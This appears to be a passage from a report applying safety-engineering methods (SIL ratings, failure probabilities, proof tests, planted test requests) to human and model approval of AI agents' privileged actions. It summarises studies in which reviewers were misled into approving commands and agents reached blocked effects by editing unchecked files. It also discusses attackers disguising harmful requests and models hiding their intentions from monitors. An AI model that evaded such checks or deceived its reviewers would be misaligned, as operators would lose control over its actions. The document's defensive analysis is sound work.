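OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and a second model reviewed the other 720. It refused seven, and the agent found another way forward in four of those cases, so the user had to step in three times instead of 720.

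The published error rates vary enormously with the test:

| System | Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first figures | 52 real cases in which the agent overreached | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Auto mode, first figures | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Overreach in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier judged |
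| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% | Not reported |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests sent for review |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% of requests sent for review |

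The 81 per cent figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its tasks made the user's goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk open. More than a third of the agents' 253 changes were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. When agents lacked the usual command, they often achieved the same effect by editing a file. An approval gateway would not have this gap if it were the only route to the endpoint. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones.

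The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic reports that in these misses the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance by treating a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite its history.

The Codex figure for prompt injection covers only attacks that run malicious code or steal data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8 per cent, although they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and is not designed to catch a model that hides its intentions.

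Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers compared people with auto mode. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The comparison favours the model, since Anthropic was evaluating its own product and the testers had no project of their own to protect. A database owner would surely refuse dangerous commands more often than the testers did.

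Going by the same results, these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent overall. Those commands were also harder for people to catch, so multiplying the two miss rates would overestimate the protection, as it does with fixed rules.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could barely inspect or control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the kind of request an approval gateway handles.

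### How much a screen may miss

If a second model in the gateway can refuse requests but never approve them, it can only reduce harm, though it will refuse some requests needlessly. It barely shortens the queue, because nearly all requests are harmless and still go to Okafor. To save Okafor's time, the model must be allowed to approve requests on its own, and then it will approve some harmful ones that Okafor never sees.

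Let s be the share of harmful requests that the screen approves. Let m₀ be the approver's miss probability with the full queue and m₁ the miss probability with the shorter one. The gateway as a whole then misses s + (1 − s) × m₁. The screen does more good than harm only if this is less than m₀, so the most it may let through is:

s = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (1 − m₁)

The table is based on 7.3 harmful requests arriving each year and the assumption that the shorter queue halves the approver's miss rate.

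| Miss rate with the full queue | Miss rate with the shorter queue | Most the screen may approve | Harmful requests approved by the screen per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 17.6% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.037 |

A screen with an 11 per cent miss rate would help the careless approver in the first row but make the other two gateways worse, because a screen must miss less to help a better approver.

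Halving the miss rate is also an optimistic assumption. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the prompts that a model passed on blocked no more overreach than people who judged every action, and took an average of 120 seconds instead of 142. If the screen in the running example removed 84 per cent of requests and none of the harmful ones, the harmful share of Okafor's queue would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,600. Harmful requests would still be so rare that Okafor might keep expecting every request to be fine.

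The original target of 0.01 harms a year is stricter than breaking even. With an 84 per cent reduction, the screen would approve about 61,000 requests a year. To meet the target, no more than one in six million of those approvals could be harmful, even if Okafor never made a mistake. None of the model reviewers in the table of error rates comes close to meeting that limit. A screen with a 7 per cent miss rate would approve a harmful request about every two years.

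The safest requests to remove from human review are therefore those that cannot do serious harm whatever the agent intends, such as a request to delete a volume the agent created that morning. A fixed rule can recognise them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises operators of the company's own product to adjust the sandbox's limits first if too many mundane actions need review.

### Whether human approval can keep up

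Wang and colleagues argue that human approval is indispensable because an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and no model can recover information that nobody gave it. They add that a second model is open to the same manipulation as the first. They reply to the objection that approval cannot scale by citing browser warnings, which once had the same problem. People began to heed the warnings after researchers reworded them and showed them less often.

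The errors of automatic review support part of this argument. Auto mode's classifier mostly erred in judging consent, and OpenAI's testers misled its automatic reviewer. Wang and colleagues also cite their April 2026 survey, in which none of the 21 systems checked intent automatically, but that evidence is weaker now that a model reviews actions by default in Claude Code.

The opposing view is that approval becomes a formality once agents act faster than people can follow. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers who approve plans without properly reviewing them and certify actions whose consequences they cannot anticipate. They want better support for overseers and do not propose removing them. The volume of requests is a harder objection to answer than inadequate review. If each request takes two minutes to judge, a company whose agents make 10,000 privileged requests an hour would need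 more than 333 approvers on duty. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, each approver would see a harmful one only about once in 40 working days.

The approver at a gateway is often not the user who started the task, and so may not know what the user intended. Okafor may know which volumes matter without knowing why a colleague started the task. The colleague knows the intent, which is a reason to ask them instead, but they may be too keen to see the task finished. For the most serious requests, the operator may need both people, which doubles the staff time.

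Human approval suits actions that are rare, hard to undo and dependent on something only a person knows, such as a first payment to a new supplier or the deletion of the last copy of some data. An approver who receives four such requests an hour has time to look at the evidence and phone the person who set the task. For frequent, reversible actions, such as restarting test servers, human approval adds little except delay, so fixed rules and a second model work better.

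Neither position works well for actions that are both frequent and irreversible, such as thousands of small refunds a day. People cannot judge them one by one, and a model with a 7 per cent miss rate would let too many bad ones through. A person can instead approve limits for the gateway to enforce, such as the largest refund, the daily total and who may receive one.

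## Checking whether a gateway with a human in it reaches SIL 2

A company that calls its approval gateway "SIL 2" could mean either of two functions. The technical function is to block any privileged call that lacks a valid approval. It depends on the gateway's code, its control of the credential and its checks on the approver's identity. The whole function is to block every harmful request, which also depends on the approver's judgement. If the approver allows the deletion of a volume that customers are using, the whole function has failed even though the technical function worked.

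An engineer may be able to rate the technical function, since every call either has a valid approval or lacks one. But the target of one missed harmful request in 730 applies to the whole function, because a request with a valid approval can still cause a customer to lose data. The term "guardrail" blurs this distinction, since people use it for prompts, filters and locked credentials. The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether the concept is too simplistic and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI.

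### Adding the failure probabilities

The whole function fails if either the gateway or the approver fails. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* describes the same dependence in a process plant, where the instrument, the alarm and the operator must all work for the protection to hold. For parts that must all work, the engineer adds the failure probabilities:

PFD of the whole function = technical PFD + miss probability

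The sum slightly overstates the risk because it counts a double failure twice. It never understates the risk, even if the two failures have a common cause.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives a standard approximation for the technical part. Chambers worked at the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator.

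PFD = λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the number of hidden dangerous faults per year and T is the time between tests in years. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests. If the gateway develops one such fault every five years and the operator tests it weekly, the PFD is 0.2 × 1/52 ÷ 2, or about 0.002. The fault rate here is only an example, since nobody appears to have published one for an approval gateway. The formula is also better suited to components that wear out than to software, whose faults tend to arrive with updates.

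Chambers notes that engineers generally treat an operator's error probability as equivalent to a PFD. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists two typical LOPA values, 0.1 for a failed operator response to an alarm and 0.01 for an error by a trained person who is not under stress. The table adds the technical PFD of 0.002 to each of these values and to the miss rates from the earlier studies.

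| Miss probability | Where it comes from | PFD of the whole function | Level from the PFD column | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Trained person without stress | 0.012 | SIL 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | Operator answering an alarm | 0.102 | None | 0.7 |
| 0.24 | Best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment | 0.244 | None | 1.8 |
| 0.30 | Radiologists in the clinic | 0.302 | None | 2.2 |
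| 0.40 | People who judged every action for Yan | 0.405 | None | 3.0 |
| 0.86 | Anthropic's paid testers | 0.866 | None | 6.3 |

With the usual credit for answering an alarm, the gateway narrowly misses SIL 1, the lowest level, which requires a PFD below 0.1. The measured rates give much worse results, although none of those studies tested a trained approver protecting a real database. The gateway would miss its target PFD of 0.00137 even with a perfect approver, because the technical PFD alone is 0.002.

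The hourly measure, which applies at 7.3 demands a year, is stricter. At that demand rate, dividing the PFD by 1,200 gives the dangerous failures per hour. The best row in the table comes to 10⁻⁵ an hour, which does not meet SIL 1 because SIL 1 requires a lower rate. According to Chambers, 10⁻⁵ is also the limit that IEC 61511 places on ordinary control systems when their failure starts an accident. The technical function alone comes to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 range.

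The operator can also calculate how many harmful requests such a gateway could receive while staying within 0.01 harms a year. With a PFD of 0.012, the limit is 0.83 a year, about a ninth of the present number. With a PFD of 0.102, it is only one every ten years. Narrower credentials and deny rules might achieve the ninefold reduction, provided they don't just remove requests the approver would have caught anyway.

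### Whether an approver earns the usual credit

The value of 0.1 comes with conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain when an engineer may count a person as an independent protection layer (IPL). They are process-safety consultants who think many companies are too reluctant to rely on people, since instruments fail too. They accept 0.1 without further calculation only if all of these are true:

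- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has explicit criteria and instructions for the response.
- A critical response does not involve several people.
- The operator can see whether the response is working.

Okafor usually has enough time, because a draft waits up to an hour and a review takes about two minutes. Explicit criteria are harder to provide, because an approver has no fixed threshold, like a temperature limit, to check against. The company can write rules for some cases, such as a rule to refuse any deletion that would destroy the last copy of data unless the data's owner confirms it.

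The approver also gets almost no feedback. A plant operator sees the pressure fall after closing the right valve, but when Okafor refuses a deletion, nothing happens to show whether it would have done harm. A gateway therefore fails at least one of the four conditions, and the company has to justify the 0.1 figure with its own calculation or data.

Unlike an alarm, an approval request doesn't signal that something may be wrong, so to the operator it resembles an alarm that is false 9,999 times out of 10,000. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* considers nuisance alarms and alarm floods in discussing how much credit to give an operator's response.

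Independence is another obstacle. Bridges and colleagues give operators no credit for correcting accidents they caused themselves, because whatever led to the first error, such as fatigue or missing knowledge, may still be present. So if the person who gave an agent its task caused a harmful request through a careless instruction, that person cannot count as the independent check on it at the gateway.

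HSE applies similar rules. According to Chambers, it gives no credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time. An approver who relies on the agent's own explanation and reads it between other jobs would fail both tests.

The better value of 0.01 needs stronger evidence. Bridges and colleagues expect a site to keep drill data that statistically support the figure it claims, or to validate the figure another way, and to audit that work. Everyone who might have to respond needs training, including holiday cover. Chambers warns that claims about human reliability are often optimistic and that even a site's past performance may not be enough to support them. British guidance also treats operators' actions as part of ordinary control, which can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, unless they meet the conditions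 for a separate check.

Chambers's main example is Buncefield, a British fuel depot where a storage tank overflowed and exploded in 2005. Before the accident, companies relied on operators both to control tank filling and to protect against mistakes. Afterwards, companies left those tasks with the operators and added an electromechanical device as the last layer of protection. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is similar because it still protects the data after an approver makes a mistake.

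### Adding a second approver

Suppose that two approvers must both accept a request, so a harmful one gets through only if both miss it. If each misses one in ten and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. But some errors will have a common cause, such as a misleading preview. A simple model separates these from the rest:

pair's miss probability = βm + [(1 − β)m]²

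Here m is each person's miss probability and β is the share of misses with a common cause. If a fifth of misses have a common cause, they contribute 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each approver also has a 0.08 chance of missing the request for a separate reason, so the chance that both do is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. The pair therefore misses 0.0264 of harmful requests, and adding the technical PFD gives 0.0284.

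That is SIL 1 in the PFD column, but it still allows about one harm every five years. Extra approvers would add little, because the shared 0.02 remains however many people review the request. With the 40 per cent miss rate from Yan's experiment, two approvers would give a total PFD of about 0.18.

The one-fifth share is an assumption, and the true share may be much higher. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reviewed human checks for a British nuclear operator. It found that two-person checks had become superficial and routine, staff believed the other person would spot any errors, and people might hesitate to challenge someone senior. Watson and Sides also point out that companies trust such checks despite little evidence that they work.

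Hospitals have the same difficulty. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes a 2021 paper in which Westbrook and colleagues studied nurses who had to double-check certain medicines. The nurses followed the rule more than 90 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the checks were independent. The study found no significant link between mandatory double-checking and medication errors.

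A second approver can make matters worse if each person relaxes because of the other. If each then misses 20 per cent of harmful requests and half of those misses are shared, the pair misses 11 per cent, slightly more than one careful approver would miss alone. The gateway can reduce this risk by hiding each approver's decision until both have answered. The company can also choose approvers from different teams, so that neither reports to the other, and give them different sources of evidence.

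### What a SIL requires besides a number

To reach a SIL, a function needs protection against design mistakes as well as a low failure probability. IEC 61508 grades this protection from 1 to 4 as "systematic capability", and a SIL 2 function normally needs parts of grade 2 or better. Developers can earn the grade by following the standard's methods from the start. For an existing part, they can instead show a long record of reliable use in similar conditions or assemble the missing evidence afterwards.

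Software developers start from written safety requirements. They have to trace each one through the design, code and tests, and assess the effect of every later change. At SIL 2, the standard highly recommends methods such as static analysis, in which a program examines code for faults without running it. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to explain why. The IEC 61511 life cycle, as Tantawy and colleagues describe it, continues through operation and modification until the company takes the system out of service.

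Architectural constraints limit the SIL a design can reach, whatever its calculated PFD. The limit depends on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of its failures are safe or detected. Under the most common method, a computer with no backup can reach SIL 2 only if at least 90 per cent of its failures are safe or detected.

Someone independent then has to assess the work. At SIL 2, a person outside the project may be enough for a familiar design, but a separate department has to assess a new or complex one. An approval gateway would probably count as new.

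Safety engineers also have to consider foreseeable attacks. Tantawy and colleagues combine the safety work with a security assessment that lists the equipment and its weaknesses, maps the routes an attacker could take, tests those routes with attempted break-ins, and estimates the remaining risk. For a gateway, those routes would include a stolen credential, a forged approval, and a change to the list of privileged endpoints.

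A gateway on ordinary cloud software would have difficulty meeting most of these requirements. It depends on the cloud company's servers, an operating system, a database, a login service and many software libraries, whose makers probably did not develop them to IEC 61508. The suppliers may also update them at any time, which weakens any argument from a long record of use. A cloud company's promise of 99.9 per cent uptime covers only outages, during which the gateway forwards nothing. The failure that matters here is forwarding everything without approval, and a gateway that does this still counts as working.

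The operator could reduce the assessment work by using a small program on its own hardware to hold the credential, verify the signature from the approver's device and call the privileged endpoint. The queue, the preview and the approval page could remain ordinary software, because a fault in them could delay or misdescribe a request but could not forge an approval. Only the small program would need the full SIL 2 assessment, and the resulting rating would apply to the technical function.

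Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that if a conventional safety function can prevent the harm, nobody has to prove that the AI itself is safe. An AI that behaves badly will then trigger the safety function too often, which makes the system less reliable but not dangerous. They leave out interaction between people and AI, so their argument supports the technical function but does not cover the approver.

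They also warn that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for software that protects people. An operator can support a technical PFD of 0.002 with 95 per cent confidence if the gateway refuses every one of about 1,500 test calls made without a valid approval. A program could make those calls in minutes, but showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours would take about 340 years of operation without one. The test calls are also good evidence only if they resemble the calls the gateway will face. Sending the same call 1,500 times tests little more than sending it once, and an attacker will look for a call that nobody tested.

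### Attacks, shared information and changing models

The calculations treat all harmful requests as equally easy to miss, but an attacker can choose the wording, timing and supporting evidence to make a request look harmless. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes how a manipulated AI system in a plant could appear to work normally while making a series of small changes, each plausible on its own, that together push the plant towards danger.

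Tantawy and colleagues show that LOPA's multiplication gives the right average number of harms whether demands arrive steadily or in bursts. It is harder to justify a figure for the probability that the approver misses a harmful request, because that depends on the share of harmful requests that come from attackers. Suppose an approver misses 1 per cent of accidental harmful requests but half of those an attacker has designed. If one harmful request in ten comes from an attacker, the average miss rate is 5.9 per cent, and attacks cause 85 per cent of the misses.

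This objection need not apply to the technical function, because a sound signature check refuses any unapproved call, however persuasive its description. For the whole function, the operator can measure how often the approver misses deceptive requests and state that rate separately. The rate will be more realistic, but it covers only the tricks the testers thought of.

Another objection is that the approver and the agent may rely on the same false information. Suppose someone has labelled a production volume "staging". The agent relies on the label and asks to delete the volume, and the gateway copies the label into the preview. The same mistake then causes the harmful request and keeps the approver from catching it.

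In an example about storage tanks, Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for a low-level alarm whose reading is part of the cause of the accident. They allow credit for an alarm from a separate instrument if the operators practise the response every year and have more than an hour to switch tanks. Similarly, a gateway can check which services are connected to the volume instead of trusting its label.

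Cyber LOPA, the method that Tantawy and colleagues propose, can show how much a connection between the agent and the gateway matters. As before, c is the chance that an attacker takes over the agent, d the chance of a direct break-in at the gateway, and k the chance of getting from one to the other. If there is no route back from the gateway to the agent, the attacker controls both with probability:

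P(both) = c × [1 − (1 − d) × (1 − k)]

If c is 0.1 and d is 0.001, multiplying them as if they were independent gives one in 10,000. If k is 0.05, the correct answer is about one in 200. The same reasoning applies to information if k is instead the chance that whatever misled the agent also misleads the approver. Nobody has measured that chance for approval gateways.

The agent's explanation can have this effect too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed how an AI company might use a coding agent internally. They argue that when the agent's explanation comes with its code, even a careful reviewer tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. They inferred this from the structure of the review process and did not observe reviewers. An approver could guard against it by making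 a first judgement before reading the explanation.

A SIL also assumes fairly stable conditions, but an agent's model may change every month. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, note that replacing the model means estimating the failure probabilities again. A new model may send more harmful requests or explain them more persuasively. Carlucci and colleagues add that monitoring rules written for the old model can suddenly be out of date.

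A rating for the technical function could survive a change of model, because the gateway makes the same check whichever model sent the call. That reason doesn't apply to a rating for the whole function. The operator can treat a new model as a modification under the safety life cycle and let the agent make fewer kinds of request until new measurements are available. If models change faster than the operator can measure their effect, the operator will never have an up-to-date figure for the whole function.

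### A rival method without probabilities

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback they receive. The next step is to list the ways in which each command could be unsafe and to trace how each could come about. Applied to the command "approve", the method might give this:

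| How the command could be unsafe | Example at a gateway |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The approver ignores a request to revoke a leaked key |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The approver accepts the deletion of a volume that customers use |
| It comes too early or too late | The approver accepts a deletion after a colleague has put the volume into production |
| It lasts too long | A standing permission for refunds remains after the sale that justified it |

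The PFD calculation mainly covers the second row. It does not count the harm from refusing a protective action, and it would omit the refund permission unless someone had thought to include it.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods on a coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, the company's safety team orders an agent to stop only after it has done damage. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the team's procedure may have been too slow. No component fails in either case, so a list of component failures could easily omit the problem.

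They also found gaps in who was responsible for what. The public documents describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but do not name anyone who keeps the underlying policies up to date. The documents name someone who can widen an agent's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it. A gateway can have the same gaps, so its operator should name one person who maintains the list of privileged endpoints and another who can withdraw the agent's permissions.

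Carlucci and colleagues deliberately give no likelihoods. They argue that there is no accepted way to break a catastrophic loss of control over AI into measurable steps, and no past case from which to estimate a rate. Numbers based on public information would look more reliable than they were. Their argument is weaker for a gateway that protects databases and payments, because losses of data and money do happen and an operator can count its own requests and errors.

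Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts can reach different results when they apply STPA to the same documents. STPA also cannot show whether an approver misses fewer than one request in 730. An operator could first use STPA to find the ways a gateway might fail, then estimate probabilities for the measurable ones.

### Certifying the layers separately

Bensalem and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities but certifying each layer of protection separately. They argue that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest hours. The operational layer blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident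 steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract, which states what the layer assumes and how likely it is to do its job if the assumption is true. What one layer guarantees becomes the next one's assumption. If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This restates the earlier sum of failure probabilities, and it also holds whether or not the layers fail independently. A more exact version multiplies the first layer's probability of working by each later layer's probability of working, given that all the layers before it worked.

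A contract would make the claim about an approver more precise. Instead of stating that Okafor refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, the operator would state that Okafor does so when the preview is accurate. The accuracy of the preview then needs its own figure. If the preview is wrong for one harmful request in 200, the gateway, preview and approver work with probabilities of 0.998, 0.995 and 0.99:

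P(safe) ≥ 0.998 + 0.995 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.983

The PFD is therefore up to 0.017, compared with 0.012 when the calculation ignored the preview. The operator can use the separate figures to see where improvement would help most. A perfect preview would reduce the total only to 0.012, because the approver would still miss one harmful request in 100.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is not yet ready for certification. An agent's steps depend on one another, so the usual statistical methods for independent trials do not apply. Uncertainties also add up, so if each of the three figures could be wrong by 0.005, the total could be wrong by 0.015, nearly as much as the PFD itself. If the layers share a language model, one weakness may affect them all. The simple bound would still be valid, but it might be too cautious to certify a system that is safe enough.

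## Testing the gateway in service and noticing its decline

A safety assessment describes the gateway as it was on the day of the assessment. Later, a colleague may create a new token, an update may break a check, or an approver may start to skim requests, and the gateway will look the same from the outside. The agent in the running example sends a harmful request only about once every 50 days, so a gateway that had stopped checking anything could appear to work for weeks.

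### Proof testing

Process plants have the same problem with shutdown valves. They deal with it by proof testing, which means making the safety function act at fixed intervals to reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden dangerous fault keeps growing until a test reveals the fault and somebody repairs it. It also warns that tests miss faults, because a test may destroy the part or require the plant to stop first, or the method may not exercise every backup channel.

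Faults that the routine test cannot reveal soon account for most of the PFD. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes an imaginary valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. Its average PFD is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, they find the faults that make up 0.009 of that rate, and the PFD falls to about 0.015. Moving it every hour instead would barely lower the PFD further, because the other 0.007 faults a year stay hidden until the shutdown and contribute 0.014.

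The same arithmetic applies to the gateway, which in the earlier example develops one hidden fault every five years. Suppose half of those faults are broken checks, which a daily test reveals, and half are new routes around the gateway, which the operator looks for every three months:

PFD = (0.1 × 1/365 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 1/4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0125 = 0.0126

That is about nine times the whole target of 0.00137, and nearly all of it comes from the routes. Checking for both kinds of fault daily would reduce the figure to about 0.0003.

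HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one, so that a test reveals a fault before a real demand does. At 7.3 harmful requests a year, weekly tests give a product of 0.14 and daily tests 0.02. HSE intends these formulas for functions that act no more than once a year, so they are only a rough guide here, but the lower figure supports daily tests wherever a program can run them.

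### A schedule for the gateway

The operator can test the gateway without risking real data by creating decoy volumes at the real endpoint and having a test program request their deletion. The program should check whether the decoy still exists as well as reading the gateway's reply, because the reply alone doesn't show what happened at the endpoint.

| Test | What the tester does | Correct result | How often |
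|---|---|---|---|
| Valid approval | Approves the deletion of a decoy | The decoy disappears | Daily and after every update |
| Expired approval | Uses a five-minute approval after six minutes | Refusal | Daily and after every update |
| Altered approval | Gets approval for one decoy and asks for another | Refusal | Daily and after every update |
| Reused approval | Uses one approval twice, then sends it to two copies of the gateway at once | One deletion | Daily and after every update |
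| Unavailable approver | Leaves a draft unanswered for an hour | The draft expires, and the agent learns why | Weekly |
| Gateway fault | Cuts the gateway off from its policy, then from its approval records | Nothing goes through, and an engineer gets an alert | Monthly, on a test copy first |
| Other routes | Tries the endpoint from the agent's machine, lists its valid credentials and compares its records with the gateway's | No connection, no unknown credential and no unexplained operation | Daily |

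Testing with a valid approval matters because a gateway that refused everything would pass most of the other tests. If the operator runs three copies of the gateway, the test program has to cover each one.

Comparing the endpoint's log with the gateway's approvals is the most useful part of the search for other routes. If the log contains a deletion that has no matching approval, somebody or something went around the gateway. The comparison finds a route only after it has been used, so it doesn't replace the attempt to connect or the credential list.

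A program can't touch Okafor's fingerprint sensor, so the daily tests need a test approver with its own key. Because that key adds a new way to approve things, the gateway should accept it only for decoys, and the program should check every day that the key fails on anything else. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* similarly warns that a plant test should itself ensure that any overrides it uses return to normal at the end, and that a second person should check the work. After a fault test at the gateway, that person would confirm that no temporary "allow" rule remains in the policy.

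### Planting harmful requests in the queue

Unlike these tests, a seeded test shows whether an approver would notice a bad request. It places a harmless imitation of a harmful request among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes planting ambiguous requests as well as plainly forbidden ones, and measuring decision time and workload as well as correct refusals.

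If the approver accepts a seeded test request, the gateway must record the miss and block the requested action. A bug could still let the action through, so the request should target a decoy made to look like a production volume. Someone outside the approval team should write the tests. That person must also prepare for approvers who phone to ask what the task was for, because a confused answer would reveal the test.

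The number of tests follows from a short calculation. If an approver misses a share m of harmful requests and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. To rule out a miss probability of m or worse with 95 per cent confidence, the operator needs enough tests that an approver that bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − m) is negative, gives:

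n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m)

For small values of m this is close to 3 ÷ m. The last column of the table assumes two tests a day.

| Miss probability to rule out | Tests with no misses | Tests with one miss | Time with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 15 days |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 5 months |
| 0.00137 | About 2,185 | About 3,460 | 3 years |

An operator can therefore collect enough test results to justify the usual credit for a human response within weeks, and the better value of 0.01 within months. Demonstrating the target of one miss in 730 would take three years, which is impractical because the agent's model will probably change several times in that period. These figures are for one approver. If three approvers share the two daily tests, testing each one takes three times as long, and pooling their results could hide one who misses many.

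An approver who misses 5 per cent of harmful requests is well within the first limit, but has only a 23 per cent chance of passing 29 tests without a miss. One miss is therefore weak evidence that an approver is bad at the job, though it is a reason to continue testing and perhaps to give the approver a break.

Seeded tests of the people who review AI agents' work are still rare. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that outside testers have planted failures to measure what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. They found no comparable published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. As precedents, they point to two tests that American regulators require: false weapons in airport X-ray images, and laboratory samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

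### What airports have learned

Airports call the practice threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them. When the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a test.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of a screener finding the item in a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in their score on the inserted images. This is good evidence that scores on planted threats measure a real skill.

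The scores on inserted images were too high, though. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the inserted images. Pistillo and colleagues expect the same bias in tests of AI oversight, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

Part of the gap could come from images that look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 test images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Leaving out nearly empty bags, which were easy to screen, had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

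This suggests that the difficulty of a gateway's tests matters more than small signs that they are tests. A request to delete "customer-database-production" for no reason is as easy to spot as a gun in an empty tray. An attacker would hide the deletion in a long clean-up job with a sensible explanation, and some of the tests should do the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses, which look like real work. For old cases where the right answer is unclear, it recommends having people judge them with plenty of time, then comparing those judgements with what approvers catch under a normal load.

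Tests also become less informative over time. At Buser and colleagues' airport, the average score rose over the four years until many screeners were near the top and the tests barely distinguished between them. The number of tests needed for a minimally reliable comparison between screeners rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the pictures, at least 10 per cent of which the airport replaced each year. An operator should retire a seeded request once approvers have seen it, and write harder ones when nearly everyone passes.

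### How the tests change the job

Two tests a day raise the apparent share of harmful requests from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That may help reviewers catch the real ones, since people miss rare things more often than common ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, scattering extra trials with known targets through the task raised the students' detection of the real targets from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

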